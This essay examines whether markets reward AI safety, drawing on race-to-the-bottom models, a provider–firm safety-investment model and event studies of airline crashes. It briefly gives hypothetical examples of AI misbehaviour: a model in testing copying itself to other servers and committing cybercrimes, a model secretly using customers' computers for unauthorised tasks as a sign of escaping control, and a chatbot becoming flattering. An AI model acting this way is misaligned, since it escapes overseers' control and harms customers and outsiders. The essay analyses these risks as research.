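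Volkswagen is also an imperfect example of a race to the bottom on safety. Much of the harm from its emissions fell on people who breathed the exhaust, whether or not they had bought the car, so a company with no competitors could have had the same reason to cheat.

### What the argument depends on

A race to the bottom happens only if being first brings a large enough advantage. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the gain from a head start disappears if the early firm keeps only half of the market. In Polborn's model, developers have little reason to loosen restrictions when technical advantage hardly matters (α close to zero). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first to AGI is enormously valuable.

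Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a lasting advantage in AI. An early product collects user data that can improve the next version. A developer with a better model can use it to write code and build the next one faster. Customers may also find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits.

But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh the benefit of being first. Askell and colleagues present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Some businesses, such as Figma, use models from several developers at once, which also suggests that a head start may not last long. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) similarly doubts that a country that won the race would necessarily gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

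The race may also never end, with developers always working on the next model. They would still have a reason to hurry, especially if they were close together. A leader far ahead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

The argument holds even if a catastrophe would harm the winner as much as everyone else. In both AGI models, a catastrophe harms all the competitors, and they still race. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. Each country expects to suffer from a shared catastrophe whether or not it builds AGI itself, so the prospect doesn't affect its decision.

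Even without competition, a firm may launch an unsafe product if the harm falls only on outsiders. In the example with perfect testing, a monopolist launches at once if selling an unsafe product would cost it less than $9 billion, whatever the damage to others. With a competitor and a head start of 70%, both firms are sure to wait only if that cost exceeds about $12.4 billion, almost two-fifths more than the monopolist's threshold. Between about $10.7 billion and $12.4 billion, each firm waits only if it expects the other to wait.

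Buyers could also stop the race by refusing to buy an untested product when a tested one is coming. In the payoff table, if these buyers are worth more than $2 billion, or a fifth of the market, finishing the tests becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The argument therefore assumes that most buyers either can't tell which product is safer or won't wait for it.

### Can an accident lose the race?

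A firm that rushes out an unsafe product may have a visible accident and lose its customers to a more careful rival. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, if both firms launch and only one product turns out to be unsafe, its maker leaves and the other firm takes the whole market.

The market a firm gains when its rival fails is a weaker reward for caution than it seems. With perfect testing, a firm whose product is safe gets the whole second-period market after its rival fails, whether it launched early or waited. A firm that skipped its tests but got lucky gains as much as one that tested. The deterrent to launching early is the cost of an accident to the firm that has it.

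The reward shrinks further when the products are similar, because one firm's accident makes the other's product look riskier too. Suppose each product has a 10% initial chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two products' safety (ρ) is 0.5, and testing misses one unsafe product in five. A firm that finds no fault in its own product lowers its estimate of the risk to about 2%. If its rival's product then fails, the estimate rises to about 20%. With $10 billion at stake, launching is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 9%, so the careful firm doesn't launch even though its rival has left the market.

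An accident can also come too late to help a careful rival, because none will be left if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Tan argues that even smaller disasters won't slow the race as long as the winner takes everything, though making each competitor liable for the damage could restore the incentive to wait. A developer is more likely to lose its lead after an accident if the race has no finish line, because it still has to sell its next model to customers who remember what happened.

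## The view that markets reward only some kinds of safety

Customers can punish a developer only for accidents they notice, and they have the strongest reason to do so when they are hurt themselves. This suggests a third view of the market, in which the other two are each partly right. Buyers reward reliability because they see it and benefit from it in daily use, but they give a developer little reward for protecting strangers or for preventing a disaster that may never come.

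According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms also have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. For example, a chatbot that slightly worsened the judgement of millions of users would hurt only customers, but few of them would see a reason to complain.

### Which accidents the market punishes

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent they are, and gives examples for AI.

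| | Harm to a customer | Harm to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a model's bad advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| **Rare, and above $100 million** | An AI coding tool adds a bug that shuts down a widely used technology platform | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

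Trout reviewed economic research, most of it theoretical, and concluded that market forces encourage care most when accidents are small or hurt customers, and do least to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance against such catastrophes, so he has an interest in finding that market forces fall short. But his company did not fund the research, and the findings about markets come from economists who were not writing about AI.

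In this research, firms give uneven attention even to harm to their customers. They fall further short of the best level of safety when customers see less of it. Reputation helps close the gap, but less so as the number of competitors grows.

Safety research raises a separate problem because its cost doesn't depend on how many customers a firm has. Suppose a $50 million project would make AI models safer in a way that is worth $1 to each of 100 million customers. A developer that served all of them could recover up to $100 million through higher prices. If four developers split the customers equally, each could recover at most $25 million, so none would pay for the project alone.

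The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raised a similar concern about markets with high fixed costs, low costs per extra customer, and products that become more useful as more people use them. Firms in such markets tend to invest too little in safety if competition is strong, and the AI market has all three features. But nobody had yet studied safety investment in the AI market directly, and the report noted that damage to a company's reputation might matter more in the long run.

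### Users and everyone else

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues that a dangerous technology is unlikely to make the world much worse if its failures mainly hurt the people who use it. His example is flying. People fly only if the trip is worth the risk of dying in a crash. Some passengers die, but on average passengers are better off than if planes did not exist.

Suppose a flight is worth $500 more to a passenger than the fare, and she values avoiding death at $10 million. A one-in-a-million risk of death costs her $10, so she flies and is $490 better off. If the risk is one in 10,000, it costs her $1,000, so she stays home and only misses the trip. If the $1,000 risk falls on people living under the flight path instead, she gains $500 by flying but leaves the world $500 worse off overall, and nothing in the market stops her from doing this every week.

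Garfinkel treats a virus that could escape from a laboratory as a different kind of danger from a bridge that might collapse. An unsafe technology can usually make the world much worse only if most of the risk falls on people who don't use it.

His argument assumes that users know the risk. A passenger who believes the risk is one in a million when it is one in 10,000 will fly and, on average, end up $500 worse off. Users can't easily judge how likely rare failures are from using an AI model, so some AI products could leave even their own customers worse off.

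Garfinkel worries less about accidents than about technologies that harm outsiders while working properly. A product that fails usually disappoints its buyer too, which gives the developer some reason to fix it. An image generator that produces sexual deepfakes on request does what its buyer wants, so its developer doesn't have that reason to change it. Garfinkel makes an exception for accidents so severe that nobody could correct the technology afterwards.

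Someone replying to Garfinkel pointed out that rivalry can make people accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air to be ready for war, knowing that some might crash. One crashed in Greenland in 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, bore part of the risk but could do little to reduce it. Garfinkel accepted the example but thought weapons were unusual, because they are extremely valuable to their owners and endanger mostly other people. He found it harder to see how accidents with ordinary commercial AI would make the world permanently worse.

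### What a customer gains from a lower risk of extinction

Customers have little incentive to pay to make human extinction less likely, even though it would kill them along with everyone else, because each customer receives only a tiny part of the benefit.

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees switches to a more careful AI developer, and the switch lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average, worth $80 million if each life is valued at $10 million. The company's employees are one eight-millionth of the people who benefit, so their share is worth $10. If the careful developer charges $11 more, the company has no selfish reason to switch.

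Even a company that cared about all of humanity might not choose the supplier with the safest models, because a developer can reduce the risk much further by sharing its safety research with every rival than by using it only in its own models. Such a customer would want to reward developers for sharing their research, not for treating safety as a competitive advantage. A developer that competes on reliability may keep a useful safety technique secret, which leaves its rivals' models more dangerous than they need to be.

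Some warning signs of a catastrophe, however, cost customers money. If a model secretly used a customer's computers for unauthorised tasks, the customer would want it stopped because of the bill and the slower service. The same behaviour might be an early sign that the model could escape human control. Customers would then unintentionally pay for some protection against catastrophe, but only against dangers that first appear as ordinary faults.

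### Pressure to improve and a minimum standard

In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied a similar distinction to Anthropic's race to the top in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. He accepts that competition improves some kinds of safety. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, its developer hurries to fix it, and rivals with the same fault then have to fix theirs. That month, after users complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering, OpenAI's chief executive said on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive that day.

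Adler objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. Every important developer has to adopt good enough practices, and a race to the top cannot make the last one do so. Dario Amodei said that rivals followed Anthropic's policy within a few months, but Adler points out that Meta took 17 months. He adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has not claimed that a race to the top would be enough. He proposes to "lift up the floor" by requiring minimum safety practices from everyone.

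Even if competition makes most developers safer, one that doesn't improve can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then about 9.6% per year. If competition leads four of them to cut their risk to 0.2%, the total falls to about 2.8%, but more than 70% of that comes from the fifth developer, whose risk hasn't changed.

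Defenders of the race to the top reply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all now have safety policies, though some are less detailed than others. Rivals also scrutinise each other's policies, as when an OpenAI researcher publicly criticised Anthropic for weak tests of whether its model could automate AI research. This is real pressure, but it came from a competitor's employee, and few customers seem likely to leave Anthropic over the same complaint.

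Competition may achieve more than Adler expects. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the rush to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, or getting a model to behave as people intend. This is plausible where alignment improves the product, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. It's less convincing where the customer intends harm, because a safe model would have to refuse the request.

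A quick repair can also fail. When Adler tested ChatGPT about a week and a half after the Sunday announcement, it was still behaving very strangely.

### How a customer's losses reach the developer

Tsoy works out how much safety the market produces when a provider gains from it only through the fees that downstream firms pay. The model has one provider and several such firms, which sell competing products to consumers. Each side maximises profit, and they act in this order:

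1. The provider decides how much safety data to train its model on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices fall as total sales rise.

Accidents cost the firms money through damaged reputations or fines. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

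c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is what the unit would cost with perfect safety training, and b is the extra cost from accidents when training is minimal. The firm's own safety data is k, and the provider's is n. With a higher β, accidents fall faster as data is added. The provider's data is less useful because it doesn't come from the firm's own business, and ρ measures how well it transfers, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the provider's data are worth 10 units of the firm's.

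Each firm aims for a fixed total of useful safety data and collects whatever the provider has not supplied. The total is

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is what a unit of data costs the firm, and A is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises. So firms buy more safety when accidents are expensive and data is cheap. If the provider invests more, the firms cut back by the same useful amount, until they collect none of their own.

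#### Why competing firms spend more

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. That is profit for the firm, but much of it comes out of the rivals' profits, so the industry as a whole gains less. Each firm therefore spends more on safety than the firms would choose if they were maximising their combined profit. Its target exceeds the industry's best level by a factor of

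((2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

where m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms, a γ of 0.5 and a β of 1, each firm aims for about 53% more useful safety data than would maximise industry profit. Trout found the same effect in older models of product safety, where makers of close substitutes may overspend on safety to win each other's customers.

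Adding competitors can also make products less safe, because each firm earns less profit and a firm that sells less saves less by preventing accidents. With the same γ and β, a firm's target is about 17% lower with five firms than with two. Even when firms spend more on safety than the level that maximizes industry profit, their products may still not be safe enough for the public, because industry profit leaves out any harm that the firms don't pay for.

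#### Why the provider spends less

The provider's safety data benefits every firm at once. As long as the firms are still collecting data themselves, each useful unit from the provider saves every one of them the cost of a unit. The total saving is mλn^ρ. If data costs the provider λₚ per unit, industry profit is highest when

n = (mρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

But the provider has to bargain for its reward. Suppose it charges by subscription, meaning that each firm covers the cost of running the model and pays a flat fee on top. The provider then receives a share φ of the saving, where φ is its bargaining power, and it chooses

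n = (φmρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

The provider therefore invests φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the industry's best level. If bargaining power and transferability are both 0.5, it invests 0.5², or a quarter, of that level.

For example, suppose there are 20 firms, and a unit of data costs $1 million for everyone. Then n units of the provider's data save the firms a total of $20√n million and cost $n million. The industry does best with 100 units, which save $200 million and cost $100 million. The provider receives only half of the saving, so it stops at 25 units, where it receives $50 million and spends $25 million. At 100 units, it would receive $100 million and spend $100 million, leaving no gain.

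The consumer's product is equally safe whether the provider collects 100 units or 25. If each firm aims for a total of 30 useful units, it adds 20 of its own in the first case and 25 in the second. The industry pays for 525 units instead of 500, so the shortfall makes safety more expensive without reducing it. As a group, the firms would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but they negotiate fees separately, and no single firm gains enough to pay for a benefit its rivals would share.

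The gap grows when the provider's work is more widely useful. With the same bargaining power but a transferability of 0.8, the provider invests about 3% of the industry's best level. The gap also grows if the provider charges by usage instead of by subscription, as many do. In the example with 20 firms and a γ of 0.5, charging by usage would reduce the provider's investment from 25% of the best level to about 15%.

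If there are enough firms, the provider may supply so much data that they stop adding their own. The provider's decision then determines how safe the finished product is. Weak bargaining power makes the product less safe, while competition between the firms makes it safer because safety becomes more valuable to each of them.

#### How far the result reaches

Tsoy derives this result from assumptions, without data on what providers spend. The analysis assumes that the firms are identical and that access to the model cannot let one of them drive the others out of business. More importantly, it covers only errors that become rarer with more training data, not catastrophes.

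The main version also has only one provider, which suffers no damage to its own reputation. Tsoy argues that neither simplification changes much. Competing providers would have to charge lower fees but would invest just as much in safety, as long as switching was costly for customers. Without switching costs, providers would compete away their profits until only one was left. Business customers who already use several models at once may face quite low switching costs, so this condition may not hold.

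Moving part of the accident cost from the firms to the provider also leaves safety unchanged, because the provider passes the cost back to them through higher fees. If that is right, it matters less whether customers blame the provider or the company that used its model, as long as one of them pays.

Neither has to pay for much of the harm to outsiders, and b does not include that harm. A firm that bears none of the damage from its accidents has no commercial reason to collect safety data.

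### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of all three views agree that accidents cost firms money, but they disagree about whether accidents cost enough to make prevention worth paying for. If reputation makes safety profitable, a firm's losses after a failure should be lasting and far larger than what it spends on fines, damages and repairs.

They also disagree about what buyers can see. Safety is verified when someone other than the seller has checked it and buyers can confirm it before buying. A safer firm can then charge for that safety, and the pressure to launch first weakens somewhat. Without verification, buyers must rely on what they notice in use, which supports the third view for common faults and the pessimists' view for rare ones.

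The first and third views differ most clearly on harm to outsiders. If customers, lenders and staff lose trust in a careless firm no matter who gets hurt, the penalty should be similar for polluting a river and selling a faulty car. If they react only to protect themselves, the penalty for polluting the river should be much smaller. Courts may not make up the difference, especially if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm.

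For AI, the dispute is partly about motives. A company that switches to a safer model may have done so because the model writes better code. A sale or an investment counts as a reward for safety only if it depends on the safety and not only on the performance that comes with it.

The last disagreement is over whether a rival's plans affect a developer's launch. On the pessimistic view, a developer tests for less time when a competitor is close, even if its customers care about safety. The third view implies that the developer shortens only the tests for dangers its customers would not notice.

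## What air crashes cost airlines and aircraft makers

Air travel is a favourable test of the view that reputation makes safety profitable. Crashes are widely reported, most of the victims are usually the airline's own customers, and other passengers can often switch to a rival the next day. If customers don't punish careless firms here, they are less likely to do so where failures are harder to see. Economists have looked at whether crashes reduce passenger numbers and share prices.

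### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved after an event beyond what the general market would predict. The researcher first estimates how the share usually follows the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

A share's return is the percentage change in its price over a day. α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly its return moves with the market's. The actual return minus the expected return is the abnormal return, which the researcher attributes to the event.

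Suppose an airline is worth $2 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day after a crash, the market falls by 0.5%, so the airline's shares should fall by 0.6%. If they fall by 1.6%, the abnormal return is −1%, and the crash has cost shareholders about $20 million.

A fall in an airline's share price after one crash is weak evidence that the crash caused it, because airline shares also move with fuel prices and much else. If the abnormal return typically varies by 2% on an ordinary day, a 1% fall could easily be chance. Averaging over 50 crashes reduces the typical error to 2/√50, or about 0.28%, so an average fall of 1% is unlikely to be chance. But Funari (2011) notes in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry* that fewer than 30 US airlines have publicly traded shares, so samples stay small.

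The abnormal return also reflects everything investors expect to follow from the crash, including lawsuits, which aren't part of the reputational penalty. This is less of a problem with airlines. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) point out in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* that airlines are insured against most direct costs of a crash but can't insure against passengers staying away. Insurers also usually base premiums on the whole industry's record rather than the individual airline's, according to Moses and Savage (1990) in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*. So the loss to the airline's shareholders should come mostly from lost demand.

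### How many passengers stay away

Borenstein and Zimmerman studied US crashes between 1960 and 1985, comparing each airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic expected without it. They found little or no effect on traffic before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes, and only weak signs of one afterward. Airlines' shares fell by a statistically significant amount after a crash, but the loss was small compared with the crash's total cost to society.

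Savage summarizes Borenstein and Zimmerman's result on demand as a temporary loss equal to 10–15% of one month's traffic, which sounds firmer than their own summary. An airline deciding how much to spend on maintenance could not have counted on losing even that much traffic after a crash.

Moses and Savage put 15% of a month's revenue at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline, but the average loss in share value at only $4.5 million. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an airline saves very little when a seat flies empty, so most of the lost revenue should be lost profit. Investors may have doubted that passengers would stay away, or the average may include many crashes from years when hardly any did. Even $40 million is small for an accident that can kill more than a hundred people.

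Savage warns that an airline may cut its fares after a crash, in which case passenger numbers understate the damage. Zotova (2017), in *Post-crash airline pricing*, compared Alaska Airlines' fares with its competitors' before and after the crash of Alaska Flight 261. Alaska's fares fell relative to its competitors', but only in the months right after the crash.

Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage reports that Wong and Yeh (2003) studied crashes there from 1981 to 1999 and found that monthly traffic fell by about 22% for two and a half months on average. The total loss was a little over half a month's traffic, roughly four times the American estimate.

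Taiwan's China Airlines filled 67% of its capacity instead of 73% in the eight months after its 1994 crash in Japan, according to an analyst cited by Hannon in FlightGlobal. If it offered the same number of seats, it carried about 8% fewer passengers over those months, a total loss equal to about two-thirds of a month's traffic. After another crash, in February 1998, the airline discounted transpacific tickets by 20–30% and shelved most of its planned new routes.

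Wong and Yeh also found that traffic on rival airlines fell temporarily, by about 5%. Some passengers may have switched airlines, but more seem to have stopped flying for a while. If the airline that crashed had a fifth of the market, in a bad month it would lose passengers equal to 4.4% of the market, and its rivals would together lose 4%. Almost half of the lost passengers would then come from airlines that had no part in the crash.

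Economists call trust in a whole industry its collective reputation, and one firm's accident can damage it for every firm. Where collective reputation matters, an airline has good reason to worry about its rivals' maintenance but can't expect to win many customers when a rival crashes.

After a crash, rival airlines' shares should rise if frightened passengers switch airlines and fall if they stop flying. Funari reports that Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) found that rivals' shares fell too, but adds that researchers have not reached a consensus on how far a crash hurts other airlines.

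### Whether investors care whose fault it was

The three main crash studies that Funari reviews estimate a two-day fall in share prices of 0.97% to 1.1% after a fatal accident. One of them, *Crisis in the Cockpit* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989), separated crashes by blame. Official investigators had traced 34 of the 56 crashes to pilot or maintenance errors. Funari reports that the other 22 had no effect on the airlines' shares. If so, an overall average fall of 1% would mean a fall of about 1.6% for crashes where the airline was at fault.

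This is the best evidence that the market penalty depends on how careful the company was. Official findings usually come long after a crash, so investors must have guessed them quite well from early reports.

Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, interpreted share prices differently. They found large movements in airline share prices after accidents but attributed them to investors using the shares for short-term trading. They concluded that these losses gave airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

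Suppliers can lose money after a crash even when they are not to blame. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021) found in *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* that engine makers' shares lost 1.64% on average on the first day and lagged the market by more than 6.5% over the next six months. The companies' income and finances suffered whether or not their engines had played a part in the accident. The first-day figure is more reliable because unrelated news can affect share prices over six months. An engine maker that is penalized regardless of fault has little extra reason to build a safer engine.

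A fine from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can reveal an airline's carelessness before anybody dies. The FAA publicises some of its fines because it expects bad publicity to deter airlines more than the money does. Funari studied 55 of these announcements from 1998 to 2006. The fined airline's shares fell relative to other airlines' shares by about 0.2% on the day of the announcement and 0.5% by the day after, but neither fall was distinguishable from chance. For fines above $1 million, the fall on the day was about 1.4%, which was also not distinguishable from chance.

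The result for the largest fines is weak evidence, however. Only five of the fines that Funari lists exceeded $1 million, and the margin of error includes a fall of more than 3%. The fines were also tiny relative to the companies' size. American Airlines' $2.5 million fine in 2004 was about 0.14% of its market value. Shares fell significantly after some medium-sized fines but not after bigger ones, so investors don't seem to have taken a larger fine as a sign of worse safety.

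Funari did find a small effect on the industry as a whole. Airline shares in general fell by 0.06–0.09% over the two days.

### Airlines that lost their good name

ValuJet was a young low-fare airline from Atlanta. In May 1996, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The airline stopped flying in June under pressure from the FAA and returned in September with far fewer flights. In 1997, it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and dropped the ValuJet name.

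Savage argues that passengers can't rank ordinary airlines by safety but can recognise and avoid a "notorious" one, which ValuJet seems to have become. Savage also found that airlines that entered the US market in the early 1990s were less safe than established ones, so passengers had some reason to be wary of new airlines.

But customers were only partly responsible for ValuJet's decline. The regulator brought about the shutdown, and three months without ticket sales would damage almost any airline. Shareholders didn't lose everything, either. In Funari's data, which still list the company as ValuJet, its market value averaged $444 million between 1998 and 2006 and peaked at nearly $1.5 billion. Klein and Leffler's theory relies on customers remembering who cheated them, and a new name makes that harder.

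Repeated accidents may do more damage than a single one. Malaysia Airlines lost two aircraft in 2014, which Akyildirim and colleagues say led the state to take it over. A missile brought down one of them over Ukraine, so the penalty again had little to do with how well the airline maintained its planes.

TransAsia Airways, another Taiwanese airline, had crashes in July 2014 and February 2015, and it closed in 2016. Suzuki, Phun and Yai (2018) were still surveying the public about the first crash when the second happened. They argue that passengers choose differently once one airline has frequent accidents. Savage says there may be a tipping point, but he knew of no research on how many crashes it takes to reach it.

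### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, which understand aircraft far better than passengers do. Yet airlines bought the 737 MAX without a standard indicator to tell pilots that two of its sensors disagreed. After the second crash, in March 2019, Boeing planned to make one standard, according to Fortune (2019). While the FAA still supported the aircraft, the flight attendants' union at American Airlines urged the airline to consider grounding its 24 MAX 8s. Within days, regulators grounded the MAX worldwide.

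Witting (2020), an event study of Boeing, Airbus and several airlines, found that investors reacted negatively to both the manufacturers and the airlines after the two crashes. In its 2019 results, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, for compensating airlines and building the aircraft more slowly. After nine months of grounding, it still had orders for more than 5,400 commercial aircraft.

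Boeing's compensation and production costs arose mainly because regulators kept the MAX grounded, and they are not part of the reputational penalty. They made Boeing's D, the total cost of an accident to the firm, enormous, even though few of its customers left for good.

Airlines had practical reasons to stay with Boeing. *Contested Skies*, a Princeton thesis, describes how Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners. An airline that gave up on Boeing therefore had one real alternative. Airbus already had years of orders to fill, and a new customer would have had to wait behind them. The airline would also have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics, while competitors that kept their Boeing orders were still due to receive a fuel-efficient plane.

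Business customers can switch AI models far more quickly than airlines can switch aircraft makers, so Boeing's ability to keep its customers is a poor guide to what an AI developer would lose after a safety failure.

Investors now seem to think Boeing's rivals can profit from its failures. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) studied eight incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell significantly around those dates, while shares of Airbus and Embraer, a smaller Brazilian manufacturer, rose. The researchers attribute the gains to competition. They found no significant effect on airlines' shares.

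The rise in Airbus's share price is the reward for safer rivals that the Taiwanese airlines did not get. But the study covers only short-term movements around eight incidents, and the higher price reflects what investors expected. It does not show whether any airline changed its order.

### What the losses would deter

The fall in an airline's market value is a rough estimate of the future profit the firm would lose, which is the term φπ/r in the deterrence condition. For the $2 billion airline in the earlier example, a 1% fall is $20 million.

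Suppose the airline could save money through a maintenance cut that raises its yearly chance of a crash by one percentage point. If customers learn of the cut only through a crash, the chance of discovery, q, is 1%. The threat then deters only cuts that save up to 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year, which a large airline could save by employing two fewer mechanics.

If the crash would kill 150 people, and each life is worth $10 million, the extra risk costs society $15 million a year. If the airline faced only the market penalty, any safety cut that saved it between $200,000 and $15 million would benefit the airline but harm society. Using 1.6%, the figure for crashes where the airline was at fault, raises the lower limit to only $320,000.

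The Taiwanese figures raise it further. An airline with $2 billion in annual revenue would lose about $92 million in sales if its traffic fell 22% for two and a half months. Even if all of that were profit, the threat of losing it would deter only cuts that saved up to about $920,000.

Share prices also suggest that investors rarely expect a crash to ruin an airline. If they gave a typical crash a 5% chance of wiping out the company, its shares would fall by about 5% for that reason alone. The average fall is about 1%, which implies that investors put the chance at no more than about 1%.

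An AI developer would have the same incentives if an accident were the only way its customers could learn that it had skipped safety tests. To deter it from skipping them, customers would have to react much more strongly than airline passengers do, or find out sooner.

### Whether small losses mean that the threat works

Those who believe reputation makes airlines safer can reply that these losses are small because the threat of losing passengers works. If that threat already makes airlines careful, the crashes that still happen are mostly bad luck, and passengers have little reason to leave an unlucky airline. If passengers knew an airline was reckless, nearly all of them might leave. Researchers would seldom observe losses that large, because few airlines would risk them.

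Mitchell and Maloney's finding supports part of this reply, since investors seemed to excuse airlines that were not at fault. Savage adds that many crashes have such bizarre causes that passengers can't tell whether to blame the airline.

If the threat of losses after a crash makes airlines safer, it should work less well on airlines with less to lose. Savage reviews several studies of this. Rose (1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that a fall in profit margins from average to one standard deviation below average was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link was statistically weak and disappeared for the largest airlines. Among smaller Canadian airlines, higher margins were associated with more accidents, although airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety. An airline in financial trouble may also have more accidents because it can't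 afford good maintenance, however much it values its reputation.

Investigators blamed the airline's pilots or maintenance in 34 of the 56 crashes that Mitchell and Maloney studied, or about 60%. Pilots at careful airlines make fatal mistakes too, so this doesn't prove that the companies were negligent. But passengers often had a reason to blame the airline, and the usual market penalty was still small. Investors also barely reacted to FAA fines, which made violations public even when there had been no crash.

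The reply is strongest for an openly reckless airline, because ordinary crashes are little evidence of how customers would treat one. It is weaker for the moderate cuts in training or maintenance that a struggling airline is more likely to make, because passengers rarely see these cuts and a crash that follows one may look like any other. Airlines also faced inspectors and courts throughout the period, so their generally good safety record does not show that customers kept them careful.

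## Why airlines became safe without competing on safety

Airlines are extremely safe. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. This record inspires the hopeful argument that AI companies will make their products safe because they don't want disasters, just as airlines don't want crashes.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a related argument. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting AI to become safe as cars and planes did, through "a process of iterative refinement." According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the risk from AI to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. The commercial version of the argument assumes that airlines became safe to protect their business, whereas LeCun's doesn't depend on the profit motive.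 Yet airlines hardly compete on safety, which we would expect them to do if passengers rewarded safer airlines.

### Why rivals should differ

Savage treats this as a puzzle, because in theory two airlines on the same route would both earn more if one were safer than the other. If they offer identical flights, they can compete only on price, and in the simplest models they cut fares until neither makes a profit. If one is safer and the other cheaper, each has customers the other can't easily win, so both can charge more than their costs.

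In Savage's model, the fares settle at

safer airline: (2c₁ + c₂ + (2v − u)d)/3

cheaper airline: (c₁ + 2c₂ + (v − 2u)d)/3

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two airlines' costs per passenger, and d is the difference in their crash probabilities. The values that passengers place on avoiding a crash are spread evenly from u to v.

Suppose the safer of two airlines spends $103 per passenger and the other spends $100. The extra $3 lowers the chance of a crash by one in a million, and the value passengers place on avoiding a crash ranges from $4 million to $20 million. The safer airline then charges $114 and attracts about 69% of passengers, while its rival charges $105 and carries the rest. They earn $11 and $5 per passenger, whereas price competition would leave them with no profit if they were equally safe.

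### Why airlines end up alike

To explain why similar airlines have similar safety records anyway, Savage goes through six conditions that the model needs.

Passengers must first differ enough in how much they value safety. If they all valued avoiding a crash at between $15 million and $20 million, the safer airline in the example could charge $115 and take every passenger, because its rival couldn't win any of them without selling below cost. As a rule of thumb, the highest value has to be about twice the lowest. Savage knew of no study that had measured this among passengers, but he expected them to vary enough, because some people pay for extra safety features in their cars or wear bicycle helmets and others don't.

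The model also requires passengers to know how safe each airline is, and this is where it fails most clearly. Passengers can compare fares and legroom, but even safety professionals struggle to estimate one airline's chance of a crash. Suppose one airline has a fatal crash every 10 million flights on average, its rival has one every 5 million, and each makes 500,000 flights a year. After ten years, there is a 37% chance that the more dangerous airline has had no fatal crash and a 39% chance that the safer one has had at least one. Service quality is not a reliable guide to safety either. Savage cites research by Rhoades and Waguespack, who found that regional airlines with more complaints had more safety incidents but found no such link among nine major US airlines.

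In a 1978 study of 30 common risks, participants dreaded commercial flying the most, well ahead of handguns and motorcycles. Savage thinks this dread makes passengers willing to pay a lot for safety, which may be one reason the whole industry is so safe. This supports the commercial argument, but a dread of flying in general doesn't help a passenger choose between two airlines.

Even well-informed passengers may reason badly. Someone who thinks "it will not happen to me" ignores the safer airline's lower risk but still notices its higher fare.

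Airlines also have easier ways to escape a price war than competing on safety. They can offer better departure times, seats or frequent-flier schemes, which passengers can check before they book.

The fifth condition is that airlines know how to produce a chosen level of safety. Savage draws on the psychologist James Reason, who compared an airline's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Removing one defence may therefore have no visible effect for years. This makes it hard for a head of maintenance under pressure to save money to show that a particular spending cut is dangerous, and the airline may become less safe without anyone deciding that it should.

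Finally, regulation must not narrow the range of safety and price too much. A legal minimum bans the cheapest and most dangerous flights, so airlines differ less. Some passengers then pay for more safety than they want, and others can no longer afford to fly.

Savage expects safety to matter more on routes where airlines from rich and poor countries compete. Between 2000 and 2007, the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million in traditional first-world countries and about 1 in 800,000 in the least safe group of developing countries. Passengers could plausibly notice a gap that large, but Savage had no evidence on whether it affected their choices or the fares.

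### Cutting safety without losing passengers

Passengers who can't tell when an airline is slightly safer also can't tell when it is slightly more dangerous, so an airline can cut maintenance, charge the same fares and keep the savings until something goes wrong.

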